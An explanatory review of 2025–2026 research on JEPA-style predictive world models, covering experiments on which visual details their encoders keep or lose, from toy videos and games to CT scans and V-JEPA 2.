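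Each model trained on a million videos, and a linear probe then read the dot's position. With a changing background, the JEPAs located the dot at least as well as a model that reconstructs pixels. They also handled brighter noise without retuning, while the reconstruction model got much worse unless retuned. This is what the designers of JEPAs hoped for.

With a fixed background, the JEPAs lost the dot, even though the team tried 100 settings for each type and level of noise. The reconstruction model still found the dot when the noise was 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

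The fixed noise is meaningless but perfectly predictable. Suppose the encoder copies some of the background pixels into the latent and ignores the dot. The background is the same in the next frame, so the predictor makes no error if it repeats its input. The copied pixels also vary from video to video, independently of each other, which satisfies the VICReg terms that guard against collapse. The total loss is therefore zero, even though the latent contains no information about the dot.

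*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that this argument shows that such an encoder reaches zero loss, but not that training prefers it. The actions determine the dot's path, so an encoder that recorded both the dot and some of the noise could also predict without error. *H-JEPA* extends the analysis to other kinds of noise and other predictors. It also notes that a predictably moving clock or fan in the background has the same advantage as a still background.

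The failure occurs with more than one way of preventing collapse. In *Contrast Encodes Inductive Bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) found it in two architectures that learn by telling the true next latent apart from false ones (contrastive learning), using both simulated and experimental data. They attribute this to fixed noise, which gives the latents the variety that the objective requires because it differs between recordings, and makes the future easy to predict because it persists within each one.

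Sobal and colleagues also trained models on videos with three dots, each in its own colour channel. The known actions move the first dot, hidden random movements move the second, and the third stays still for the whole video. The table gives the probe's error as a fraction of the square's side. Always guessing the centre gives an error of about 0.30.

| Model | Dot moved by known actions | Dot moving at random | Stationary dot |
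|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with a contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised training on the positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

Both JEPAs located the stationary dot but did badly on the dot that an agent would control, where the VICReg model did worse than a network with random weights. Inverse dynamics trains the encoder so that the action can be inferred from two successive latents. It tracked the controlled dot but lost the stationary one, because a dot that never moves provides no information about the action.

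The second column also helps interpret the first. The probe uses latents that the predictor rolled forward from the first frame, so no model can get an error much below 0.18 for a dot whose later movements are unknown. The contrastive JEPA has nearly the same error, 0.193, for the controlled dot. Its latents may therefore record roughly where that dot started but not where the actions took it.

### A game of Pong without the ball

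Levy and colleagues describe a 2026 post by the Enigma Team, *The Obsessed Encoder*, in which a small pattern was added to the images. When the pattern stayed the same throughout each sequence, it took up most of the latent, leaving little room for the rest of the scene. When it changed at every observation, the encoder ignored it.

Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MotionJEPA*, found something similar in simple video games. They tested LeWorldModel, a JEPA whose predictor receives the player's actions and whose regulariser holds the latents to a Gaussian distribution. In their version of Pong, the player controls both bats, the ball moves fast and the score changes slowly. They trained the model on ten million random episodes, then used large nonlinear probes to detect information in the latents even if it was hard to extract. A probe error of 0 means a perfect reading, and 1 means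 the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Inverse dynamics | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

A probe can find the ball even in an untrained network, because random weights still pass most of a simple picture through. So training with the default settings removed the ball and the bats from the network's representation. The team saw this happen during training in a second game, in which a dinosaur jumps over a cactus. The error for the dinosaur's position fell to about 0.1 in the first 5,000 steps, then rose to 1.0 by step 20,000 and stayed there. The problem did not show in the training loss.

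Tuning the strength of the regulariser restored much of the information about the ball in Pong, but it failed in a golf game with moving obstacles, where the tuned model still encoded the grain of the wooden background (error 0.110) but neither kind of obstacle (errors 1.001 and 1.002). Karmann and colleagues also tried a version with a stop-gradient on the target, as in V-JEPA 2. The ball's error in Pong was 0.174, but neither the dinosaur nor the cactus in the dinosaur game could be read from the model's representation.

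Their own remedy, MotionJEPA, subtracts each frame from the next to produce a difference image, in which everything that stands still disappears. A second encoder turns this image into a code, and training requires that a small network can predict the code from the latents of the two frames. The latents therefore have to record what changed. With the same settings for all three games, every feature had an error below 0.1.

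The lost information matters for planning. Karmann and colleagues added a fixed wood-texture background to four simulated control tasks and had each model plan towards a goal latent. At the shorter of two planning distances, LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4 percent of trials on average and MotionJEPA in 81.8 percent.

These results fit the idea that JEPAs prefer slow features, but the latents can also encode a moving object at the expense of one that stands still. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls. One moves by itself and bounces off the walls, while the other moves only when the agent acts on it. The task is to bring the controlled ball to a target without hitting the other. Across pairs of frames, the distance between the two latents grew with the distance between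 the self-moving ball's two positions (a rank correlation of 0.40), but for the controlled ball the correlation was almost zero.

Zhu and colleagues measured only distances, so a probe might still have found weak information about the controlled ball. But their planner also uses distances, and it reached the target in 1.1 percent of trials. When they added a training loss for predicting both balls' positions from the latents, success rose to 92.4 percent.

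### A coin flip that decides the reward

A model that knew the actions could predict the dot and the controlled ball, so these failures involve details that an encoder could have kept without making prediction harder. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, studied an unpredictable detail that determines what an agent should do.

Each picture is 12 by 12 pixels, in greyscale. The background consists of four wave patterns that shift by a fixed rule from one frame to the next. A patch of three by three pixels in one corner, a sixteenth of the picture, plainly shows a single bit. In the central case, the agent earns a reward if its action matches the bit.

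Pendharkar varies two properties of the bit independently, giving four combinations. The bit is controllable if the agent's action sets its next value, and relevant if it determines the reward. For the uncontrollable bit, Pendharkar also varies the probability that it keeps its value at the next step. At 0.5 the bit is a fresh coin flip at each step, and at 1.0 it never changes. The reward rule stays the same, so changing this probability changes how predictable the bit is without changing how much it matters to the reward.

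Six training objectives use an identical encoder:

- Pixel reconstruction trains the latent to reproduce the image.
- Plain JEPA predicts the next latent. It uses a slowly averaged teacher, as V-JEPA 2 does, together with VICReg-style terms against collapse.
- Action-conditioned JEPA also gives the agent's action to the predictor.
- Controllability-based JEPA adds an output that infers the action, which should favour whatever the actions change.
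- Inverse dynamics also learns from the actions, and Pendharkar tests it with both random and informed choices.
- Reward-grounded JEPA adds a loss based on reward labels.

A linear probe then reads the bit. The table shows the probe's accuracy, averaged over three training runs, when the uncontrollable bit is a coin flip. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
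|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Action-conditioned JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Reward-grounded JEPA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

Plain JEPA scored 0.51 on the uncontrollable bit that decides the reward, and action-conditioned JEPA scored 0.52. Inverse dynamics also scored 0.52 when the agent acted at random. It scored 1.00 when the agent mostly chose the rewarded action, but each action then revealed the bit. Reconstruction kept the bit because it kept everything. Only the reward-grounded version kept the two relevant bits and dropped the two irrelevant ones.

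A separate nonlinear estimate also found almost no information about the decisive bit in plain JEPA's latents, so the linear probe's result wasn't just due to its weakness. The latents had an effective rank (roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably) of about 40, so they hadn't collapsed. In a second environment, a small grid world, plain JEPA again scored 0.51. Action-conditioned JEPA scored 0.61, but its results varied widely between runs.

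The knob provides the best evidence that predictability is responsible. In a third environment with larger pictures, plain JEPA read the bit perfectly when it never changed but scored only 0.61 when it was a coin flip. Reconstruction scored 1.00 throughout.

Unpredictability doesn't explain the whole table. Action-conditioned JEPA also missed the controllable bits, even though its predictor received the action that sets their next value. In the introduction, Pendharkar calls the controllable and relevant case trivial because every objective should keep such a bit, but action-conditioned JEPA did not. Something else in the training, perhaps the rich moving background or the short training run, must also have kept the model from encoding the bit. The 0.67 for controllability-based JEPA is an average of one run with a perfect score and two that stayed near chance.

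The reward-grounded remedy needs few labels. With reward labels on 1 percent of the 20,000 training transitions, the probe scored 0.72. With 2 percent it scored 0.77, just above the 0.75 that Pendharkar counts as keeping the feature, though it was still wrong almost one time in four. With 5 percent it scored 1.00. Other tasks would probably need more labels. Here the action and the reward together reveal the bit exactly, so each reward label is as good as a label for the bit itself. The success of a household chore depends on many details at once, so a single reward would give much less information about any one of them.

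Pendharkar also compares the latents with a bisimulation distance, which measures how much two states differ in the rewards that can follow from them. This distance is 1.0 for two states that differ only in the decisive bit. In a single training run, plain JEPA's average latents for the two values of the bit were 0.105 apart after scaling by their spread, compared with about 2.0 for reconstruction and for a supervised encoder.

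### An unpredictable light that helps predict something else

In Pendharkar's pictures, the uncontrollable bit determines the reward but affects nothing else, so an encoder trained without rewards gets no signal that the bit matters. Levy and colleagues tested what happens when an unpredictable feature affects the rest of the scene.

The videos are collages of small photographs, and the latent has only three numbers, so the encoder can't keep everything. In the first experiment, a frame contains two photographs, A and B, and a small patch that serves as a traffic light. At each step, the program replaces one photograph with a new one and keeps the other. With probability $q$, the current light determines which one is replaced, green for A and red for B. Otherwise the choice is random. The light takes a new random colour in every frame.

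Changing $q$ therefore leaves the light equally unpredictable, and each photograph still survives half of the time. It changes only how much information the light gives about which photograph will not survive, from none at $q=0$ to 0.19 bits at $q=0.5$ and 1 bit at $q=1$.

As $q$ increased, a probe read the light's colour from the latent more accurately. Ranking features by predictability would give the light the same low rank in all of these videos. Accuracy rose at all three regulariser strengths the team tried, although it rose less with a stronger regulariser.

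The team also checked that the predictor had learned something. At $q=1$, its output was closer to the latent of the true next frame than to the latent of an impossible frame in 77 percent of cases. When they shuffled the predictions between videos, the figure fell to 50 percent.

A second experiment shows that an encoder can lose a feature when something unrelated becomes more predictable. Each frame now has photographs in four positions, grouped into two pairs, A with B and C with D. From one frame to the next, the photograph at B always moves to A, the one at A moves to B with probability 0.6, and the one at D moves to C with probability 0.9. When a photograph doesn't move, the program puts a new random one in the position it would have moved to. Levy and colleagues varied only the probability that the photograph at C moves to D, from 0.6 to 1.

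At the low end, probes recognised the photographs in A and B better than those in C and D. At the high end, they recognised those in C and D better, in all three training runs and at every strength of the regulariser. A and B themselves had not changed, and neither pair helps predict the other. The encoder gave A and B less of the latent because C and D had become a better use of it.

The size of a group also matters. In the third experiment, A and B copy each other with probability 0.85, and they compete with a ring of 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographs that pass along the ring with an average probability of 0.93. Each photograph in a larger ring is just as predictable, but the latent can't hold them all. If the encoder keeps only part of the ring, it loses some of the photographs that would have predicted the others. The ring's photographs became harder to recognise each time the ring grew, and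 with 16, the probes recognised A and B better than the ring's photographs. This reversal was less reliable with a weaker regulariser, appearing in only one of three runs.

The team kept the total displayed area of the ring nearly constant, so larger rings had smaller photographs. They acknowledge that part of the decline could come from the photographs being harder to see.

### Steering what the encoder keeps

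If features enter the latent in groups, a change aimed at one feature should also affect the others in its group. Levy and colleagues tested this in two ways, using the two pairs of photographs.

The first test added a loss that rewards the encoder for keeping a coarse version of photograph C. At the highest weight on this loss, probes recognised D almost as well as C, although no loss referred to D. Photographs A and B became harder to recognise. These results come from one training run per setting.

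In the second test, the predictor received the current photograph C directly through a separate encoder, so the main encoder's latent no longer had to carry C to help predict D. Over most of the range, D became easier to read from the main latent, as the theory predicts. But at the lowest setting, where C moved to D with probability 0.6, the extra input made D harder to read. A also became easier to read and B harder, which the theory doesn't explain because it assigns value to them only as a pair.

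In the first test, as with Pendharkar's reward labels and the position labels of Zhu and colleagues, someone who already knows what matters adds a loss for it. The experiments with C and D show that the label need not be for the feature itself. If a person can't write a loss for a detail they care about, a loss for something that predicts the detail, or that the detail predicts, may be enough.

Experiments with real actions so far offer little support for Levy and colleagues' inference that training with actions favours what an agent can affect. In Pendharkar's comparison, giving the action to the predictor left the controllable bits at 0.51. LeWorldModel also receives actions, and with its default settings it lost the bats in Pong and the controlled ball in the two-ball scene. But neither of those two studies trained the same model without actions, so actions may have helped by an amount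 too small to see.

### Two results about unpredictable features

Pendharkar concludes that predictive training discards a decisive feature if it is unpredictable, while Levy and colleagues conclude that it may keep one. Both accept that training discards a feature that is random and predicts nothing, such as Pendharkar's bit or the traffic light at $q=0$. Levy and colleagues explain the bit's loss by their theorem on predictive closure, since the bit adds uncertainty about its own next value and removes none about anything else. Pendharkar and Levy and colleagues differ on how far to generalise from this case. A random light that traffic obeys helps predict the traffic, so it differs from one that only the reward depends on.

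The same account explains the earlier experiments. The encoder drops a background that changes in every frame because it adds uncertainty, which leaves room to encode the dot. A fixed background adds no uncertainty, so the encoder can encode it instead of the dot.

The studies' findings about the size of the latent are harder to reconcile. In the experiments with photographs, competition for space in a latent of three numbers drives every result. But when Pendharkar widened the latent from 16 to 1,024 numbers, plain JEPA's score for the decisive bit rose only from 0.51 to 0.56. If the bit had been lost only for lack of space, a latent 64 times as large should have raised the score more. The other experiments also suggest that lack of space is not the whole explanation. Sobal and colleagues used 512 numbers for three dots, and Karmann and colleagues used 192 for a game whose state, apart from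 velocities, can be described completely with six.

One possible answer is that a wider latent has no spare room, because a regulariser that requires all the numbers to vary independently makes the encoder fill the extra ones with something. A fixed pattern has almost unlimited fine detail, and as Levy and colleagues point out about the Enigma Team's result, all of it can be predicted without error. The same is true of Pendharkar's moving waves, since any quantity computed from a pattern that moves by rule is as predictable as the pattern. Every replacement for a dropped variable is easier to predict here than a coin flip, whereas in the Gaussian world of Klindt and colleagues every replacement was harder to predict than the variable it replaced.

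The other possible answer is that the bit would disappear even without competition from other features. Pendharkar's encoder seems to have had directions to spare, since its latent of 128 numbers had an effective rank of about 40. But the bit only makes the prediction worse, and in the linear networks of Littwin and colleagues, the weight of such a feature shrinks even if nothing else needs the space.

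On either answer, a larger latent mainly helps retain features that make something predictable. It can hold a larger group of related features, but it still leaves out a feature that predicts nothing. This would make the two sets of results compatible, though nobody has tested it directly. Levy and colleagues kept the latent at three numbers throughout, and Pendharkar's bit never predicted anything else. An experiment with the traffic light and a wide latent would show whether the latent keeps a useful but unpredictable feature when it has room.

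### From toy worlds to natural video

The experiments show that an encoder can avoid collapse, reach a low training loss and still fail to encode a visible feature on which success depends. Because each study changed one property at a time, they also show that making a feature more predictable, or more useful for predicting other features, made it easier to read from the latent.

These experiments can't show how often the failure occurs in natural video, because their designers chose how often it would occur. Pendharkar built a bit that is independent of everything else in the picture, and says the aim was to demonstrate the failure rather than estimate its frequency. Few things in a real street or kitchen are that independent. A traffic light changes what the cars do. A crack in a cup may have no visible effect during a clip, but it occurs alongside other signs of wear. But natural video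 is also full of fixed backgrounds, and Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dashboard camera video might track the easily predicted clouds instead of the traffic.

These experiments also differ from V-JEPA 2 in size and training method. Their largest encoder is tiny compared with V-JEPA 2's one billion parameters, and a small network that sees one kind of scene can reach a low loss while learning far less than a network that has to fill in millions of different videos. Levy and colleagues leave measuring their effects in large systems to future work, and Pendharkar calls the behaviour of large pretrained JEPAs an open question.

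The toy results give conflicting evidence about whether an encoder would keep the name printed on the mug on the kitchen table. The name stays the same throughout a clip and differs between clips, like the fixed noise behind the dot, which the encoders kept at the expense of everything else. But those encoders could see the noise in one frame and repeat it in the next. V-JEPA 2's masks cover the same region throughout a clip, so a masked name is hidden in every frame as long as the mug and the camera stay still.

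## Tests on large trained encoders

No part of a goal image is hidden, so the goal latent depends only on the encoder, which may record a visible name accurately even if the predictor could never have inferred it. In large networks trained on real data, researchers have found that the predictor loses much more detail than the encoder does.

### Disease in CT scans

Medical scans make a good test because doctors have decided which details matter. The liver sits in roughly the same place in everyone, so a model can predict most of it from the surrounding organs, but a tumour can appear almost anywhere in it. In *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging*, Drexel, Kainz and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA on 113,611 CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. They then froze the weights and replayed the training procedure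 to see what happened to signs of disease.

Their model, TAP-JEPA, resembles V-JEPA in having a slowly averaged teacher, a stop-gradient and an L1 loss. It cuts each scan into cubes 24 mm on a side. In each training step, the encoder receives about 16 percent of the cubes inside the body, and the predictor estimates the teacher's latents for the rest. For the replay, the team used the same mask generator on scans that were not in the model's training data and had outlines marking the diseased regions. These scans came from two collections, one of abdomens and one of chests.

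Averaged over seven kinds of disease and 1,600 masks per scan, the mask completely covered a diseased region 70 percent of the time and left it completely visible less than 5 percent of the time. When the mask covered the whole region, the nearest visible cube was typically 20 to 25 mm away. The predictor therefore mostly had to infer disease from tissue some distance from it.

Each hidden cube has two latents, one the teacher computes from the complete scan and one the predictor estimates. Drexel and colleagues trained linear probes on each latent to tell which organ or structure the cube belongs to and whether it contains disease. To measure how much a probe can guess without information about the tissue, they gave other probes only the cube's position and some facts about the mask. In the table, 0 is the score for guessing and 1 is perfect.

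| What the probe reads | Position only | Predictor's estimate | Teacher's latent | Signal lost in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy, abdomen | 0.294 | 0.820 | 0.886 | 11.2% |
| Disease, abdomen | 0.064 | 0.298 | 0.434 | 36.7% |
| Anatomy, chest | 0.456 | 0.925 | 0.956 | 6.2% |
| Disease, chest | 0.034 | 0.243 | 0.341 | 31.8% |

The last column divides the drop from teacher to predictor by the teacher's advantage over position alone. For disease in the abdomen, this is 0.136 / 0.370. In both collections, the predictor loses about 25 percentage points more of the disease signal than of the anatomy signal, and a second version of the position-only probe gave nearly the same difference. The predictor still retains about two thirds of the disease signal, so the tissue around a lesion often carries some information about the lesion.

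The team also measured the direction of the errors. By the median argument, an L1 predictor should output healthy tissue when its input contains no sign of a rare lesion. They paired each diseased region with a control, a region of the same shape in the same organ with no annotated disease, and hid both. Then they measured where the predictions fell along a line through the latents, with the teacher's latent for the control at 0 and its latent for the diseased region at 1. If the input contained no sign of the disease, both predictions would be at 0.

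For liver lesions, the predictor put the control at 0.18 and the lesion at 0.45. The gap shrank by 72.4 percent, mostly because the lesion moved towards the control. The shrinkage was greater where the nearest visible tissue was farther away, rising from 67.4 percent within 24 mm to 83.4 percent at 96 mm or more. Across six kinds of disease, the shrinkage ranged from 17.9 percent for lung scarring to 72.4 percent for liver lesions. The diseased region moved farther than the control in all of them except kidney lesions.

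Part of this shrinkage is unrelated to disease, because predictions vary less than their targets in almost any direction. Along random directions, the gap for the liver pairs shrank by 56 percent on average. The gaps for liver lesions and two kinds of widespread lung change shrank more than this baseline, the gap for lung nodules shrank about as much, and the gaps for kidney lesions and scarring shrank less. Scarring often distorts the tissue around it, which may be why the predictor could infer so much of it.

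### A lesion in full view

The teacher encodes complete scans, so its latents show what an encoder records when nothing is hidden. A linear classifier trained on them ranked a diseased region above a control 94 percent of the time for scarring, 91 percent for collapsed or filled-in lung (atelectasis and consolidation) and 88 percent for hazy patches called ground-glass opacity. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the classifier reached only 71 percent for liver lesions, 69 percent for kidney lesions and 64 percent for nodules.

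The encoder therefore records some diseases well that the predictor often misses. Its latents contain less about small, isolated lesions, which fits the idea that the encoder learns less about details that don't help prediction. But lesion size may also contribute, since a nodule can be much smaller than a 24 mm cube, and Drexel and colleagues did not train a model with a different objective on the same scans. They also cite a benchmark by Chevli and others in which small, low-contrast findings were hard to detect whatever the encoder's training objective. We can't tell from their results alone how much of the weakness comes from latent prediction.

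They tested directly whether a visible lesion helps the predictor. They replaced the latents of a visible diseased region with the average latent of unaffected tissue from the same organ, then measured the loss on hidden cubes 24 to 96 mm away. For all six kinds of disease, replacing a control region in the same way raised the loss more than replacing the diseased region did. The difference was larger than chance would explain for four of the six, where it was 13 to 27 percent of the increase in loss from replacing the control region.

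This suggests that a lesion is less useful than ordinary tissue for predicting its surroundings, though it is still useful. The result also depends on the strength of the intervention. When the team moved the latents only a quarter or half of the way towards the average, replacing the lesion raised the loss more than replacing ordinary tissue did for five of the six kinds.

The team also trained a probe to diagnose a whole scan from all its cubes, then deleted every cube that overlapped the disease. For liver lesions, kidney lesions, scarring and nodules, the probe's score fell by at most 0.45 percent of the gap between typical positive and negative scans. For collapsed or filled-in lung, it fell by 10.5 percent of that gap.

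The experiment doesn't show that the encoder had lost the lesions in the first group. In a transformer, every cube's vector draws on the others, so information about a lesion can spread to cubes that the team did not delete. The probe may also rely on cues other than the lesions themselves. For example, a model that received only scanner settings and other facts about how the scan was taken detected kidney lesions with a score of 0.632, compared with 0.584 for the probe on the encoder's latents. Perhaps hospitals scan patients with suspected kidney disease differently.

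Such shortcuts can let a model score well on the usual benchmarks despite losing local detail. TAP-JEPA's frozen latents worked about as well as those of the best CT encoders for classifying whole scans. They did best on a set of abdominal scans, about as well as two other encoders on one set of chest scans, and slightly worse than both on another.

Drexel and colleagues also prove that the training signal is independent of clinical importance. If doctors changed their minds about which findings mattered but the scans and masks stayed the same, every loss and gradient would be unchanged. The argument applies to names on mugs as well. It also applies to pixel reconstruction, except that reconstruction has to keep every detail anyway.

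### What class labels can and cannot show

Most of the evidence about V-JEPA 2's encoder comes from classification. Assran and colleagues trained probes on the frozen latents it produced from fully visible clips and images, and did the same for three encoders trained on still images. DINOv2 learned from images alone, while SigLIP2 and Perception Encoder learned from images paired with text. The table gives accuracy in percent for the one-billion-parameter V-JEPA 2 at its standard resolution.

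| Task | Mainly tests | V-JEPA 2 | DINOv2 | SigLIP2 | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | motion | 75.3 | 50.7 | 49.9 | 55.4 |
| Diving-48 | motion | 90.1 | 82.5 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Jester | motion | 97.7 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Kinetics-400 | appearance | 86.6 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 88.5 |
| COIN | appearance | 90.7 | 90.7 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| ImageNet | appearance | 84.6 | 86.1 | 88.0 | 87.6 |

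V-JEPA 2 is well ahead on motion and slightly behind the text-trained encoders on appearance. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of latent prediction, because the encoders were trained on different data, and Assran and colleagues say that only the complete systems are comparable. The image encoders also process each frame separately, so the probe has to infer motion from a series of stills.

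As with I-JEPA, these scores are weak evidence about fine detail. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the right label carries at most about 10 bits of information, and Anna's mug and Ben's mug have the same label. The labels in Something-Something v2 describe the movement and deliberately call each object "something" instead of naming it.

Classification also tends to test the kind of information that a JEPA should keep. You can usually tell that an object is a mug from either half of it, so its class is largely predictable when the other half is masked. High accuracy confirms that the encoder keeps such information, but doesn't show whether it keeps a detail that is visible in only one place.

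A few older tests measure something other than classification. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*, a linear probe on I-JEPA's latents counted the objects in computer-generated scenes with 86.7 percent accuracy and estimated depth with 72.4 percent. A masked autoencoder of the same size did better at counting (90.5 percent) and equally well on depth. DINO, an earlier version of DINOv2, matched I-JEPA at counting but reached only 53.4 percent on depth. It learned to give similar latents to different crops of an image, and enlarging a crop makes objects look closer. DINO's network was also smaller, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

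I-JEPA's encoder thus kept spatial information that DINO's had partly lost, although number and depth are still coarse properties. The same paper's decoded pictures are imperfect evidence even about the predictor, because the I-JEPA team averaged its output over all the patches of a block before decoding it into an image. This averaging may have removed some of the detail that seemed to be missing.

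### Adding a loss for visible patches

Classification rewards an encoder for describing a whole scene, but a robot also needs to know what is at each point. Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, changed the training to give each patch a more precise latent. V-JEPA 2's loss counts only the hidden boxes, so nothing directly rewards the encoder for describing a visible patch well. V-JEPA 2.1 counts the visible patches too. *Human-JEPA*, which builds on V-JEPA 2.1, writes the loss in this form:

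$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\lVert \hat s_{\text{hidden}}-\mathrm{sg}(s_{\text{hidden}})\rVert_1}_{\text{as in V-JEPA 2}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{\lVert \hat s_{\text{visible}}-\mathrm{sg}(s_{\text{visible}})\rVert_1}_{\text{new}} .$$

The new term changes what is predictable. If the name on the mug is in a visible patch and the teacher's latent records it, the predictor can now predict that patch correctly only if the encoder's output includes the name. Leaving the name out therefore raises the loss, even if the name doesn't help predict the rest of the picture.

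Mur-Labadia and colleagues also applied the training loss to several intermediate layers of the encoder. According to TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026), this helps local spatial information reach the final layers. The researchers also trained larger models on more data and gave images and videos separate input stages.

A linear probe on the new latents estimated depth in photographs of rooms with a root-mean-square error of 0.307. In grasping tests with a real robot, the success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with V-JEPA 2. On Something-Something v2, where the labels don't depend on most local detail, accuracy rose only from 77.3 percent for the best V-JEPA 2 model to 77.7 percent. These figures reflect all the changes together, so they don't show how much the visible-patch term contributed.

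But if the encoder gradually drops the name, the teacher does too, and then neither half of the loss penalises the omission. Something like this happened in *Human-JEPA*, which continued training the 300-million-parameter V-JEPA 2.1 on videos of people, with the same kind of loss and a newly initialised predictor.

Training seemed normal for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Over the next 40, the encoder's information about body parts and clothing collapsed, while the training loss kept falling. By the end, a probe's score for locating people's joints had dropped from 0.614 to 0.110. Accuracy at naming people's actions fell only from 70.8 to 66.5 percent, so a classification test would have missed most of the damage. A more powerful probe could still recover many of the body parts but not the clothing. Lower learning rates gave a lower final loss but a worse encoder.

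Two changes helped preserve detail. The first used a frozen copy of the original encoder to supply the targets for the visible patches, so those targets could no longer change along with the encoder. This prevented the sudden collapse, but information about clothing still faded slowly. The second added still photographs of people to the training data, which preserved most of the detail even without the frozen copy.

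This is the clearest case so far of a large JEPA encoder losing visible detail as its loss improved. But it happened during additional training on narrower data, and Meta's released model did not have the problem. *Human-JEPA* attributes the collapse partly to the new predictor, whose early errors sent misleading gradients into the encoder.

### Telling one person from another

The closest available test of whether an encoder can distinguish Anna's mug from Ben's uses photographs of people. Given a photograph of one person, a program has to find other photographs of that person in a large collection. Everyone in the collection belongs to the same class, so the latent must contain details of individuals, such as their clothes.

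*Human-JEPA* ran this test on several frozen encoders, training a small network on top of each. The closest match showed the right person 69.7 percent of the time with V-JEPA 2.1, 70.6 percent with Sapiens2 (an encoder trained specially on images of people), and 75.9 percent with DINOv3 (a general image encoder). So V-JEPA 2.1's encoder records a good deal about individuals, even though it wasn't trained to tell them apart.

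The effect of further training on this ability depended on the mask. With V-JEPA's usual masks, the score fell to 52.4 percent. When the model had to predict the second half of each clip from the first, the score was 70.4 percent. The data, the frozen targets and the amount of training were the same in both cases.

*Human-JEPA* attributes the difference to the usual masks, which let the model fill gaps by copying from nearby visible regions, so the training goes into strengthening that copying. I'm not fully convinced that this explains the loss of identity information, because the model has to represent a person's appearance in order to copy it.

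Another possible reason is that the new mask made clothing useful for prediction, so training favored encoding it. The usual masks can hide a jacket for a whole clip, which makes it unpredictable, whereas the first half of a clip normally shows the jacket that the second half will contain. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Anticipating what happens next

Forecasting also involves the predictor. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on Epic-Kitchens-100, a collection of cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view. Each clip stops one second before an action begins, and a probe predicts the action from the encoder's latent of the clip and the predictor's estimate of the latent one second ahead.

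The probe can give five answers. With the best V-JEPA 2 model, these included the right verb 63.6 percent of the time, the right object 57.1 percent and the right combination 39.7 percent, averaged over classes. The best earlier system, PlausiVL, scored 55.6, 54.2 and 27.6 percent. V-JEPA 2 improved more on verbs (8.0 points) than on objects (2.9 points).

Assran and colleagues show one failure in which the probe's answers included closing a door and putting down a package of spices. These answers made sense in the scene, but the object was a package of tea, and the difference would matter to someone who wanted tea.

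The cause of this failure is hard to determine from one example. The print on the package may have been too small to read at that resolution, the encoder may have discarded it, or the probe may not have learned to use it. Because the probe received the output of both networks, the test can't distinguish information lost in the encoder from information lost in the predictor.

*Human-JEPA* does separate them, on a different set of videos and with V-JEPA 2.1. A probe had to name an action after the encoder had processed only the first half of the clip. Its accuracy was 78.9 percent with the encoder's latent alone and 75.9 percent when it also received the predictor's estimate of the second half. The encoder's latent already held the information the probe needed. The paper's own predictor, which was trained to forecast, made almost no difference (79.9 percent without it and 80.0 percent with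 it).

### Giving the predictor more information

In the synthetic videos with photographs, giving the predictor extra information changed what the encoder kept. Designers of image models have also tried this.

In the image world models of Garrido and colleagues (2024), the predictor receives the colour change applied to an image as an input. Suppose the brightness $c$ of a mug varies between photographs with variance 1. A program adds a random amount $d$, also with variance 1, to the context before it reaches the encoder, so the context has brightness $c+d$ while the target still has brightness $c$. Without $d$, the predictor's best estimate of $c$ is $(c+d)/2$, with an average squared error of 0.5. With $d$, it can subtract $d$ from the context's brightness and make no error, provided that the encoder recorded that brightness.

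The linear networks of Littwin and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect on the encoder. Without $d$, the regression coefficient $\rho$ for brightness is 0.5, so a five-layer encoder learns a weight of $0.5^5$, or about 0.03, for brightness. If the predictor makes perfect use of $d$, both the coefficient and the weight become 1. With the same random colour change, the encoder can therefore be nearly invariant to brightness or preserve it in full, depending on whether the predictor uses $d$. In the second case the latent is equivariant, which means it changes with brightness in a way the predictor can calculate.

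*Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations*, by Huang, Li and colleagues, gives the predictor a caption of the image. For each hidden patch, the predictor can use the few words relevant to it. If the caption mentions a mug with "Anna" on it, the predictor can predict the hidden name, so a target latent that records the name no longer causes an unavoidable error.

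The effect on the encoder is less clear than in the colour example. The caption may make some visible features redundant, because the encoder no longer has to preserve clues to what the caption already states. But the predictor also has to match each word to a part of the picture, which requires a latent that describes the visible objects precisely.

Huang and colleagues report that their model outperforms contrastive methods, especially on tasks that need fine-grained visual understanding. This suggests that the latents hold useful detail, but testing invariance would require changing one detail in an image and measuring how far the latent moves.

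Unlike masks, captions also reflect human judgement, because people tend to mention what they consider important. Training with captions should therefore make the details people write about more predictable, while a chip in the glaze that no caption mentions stays as unpredictable as before.

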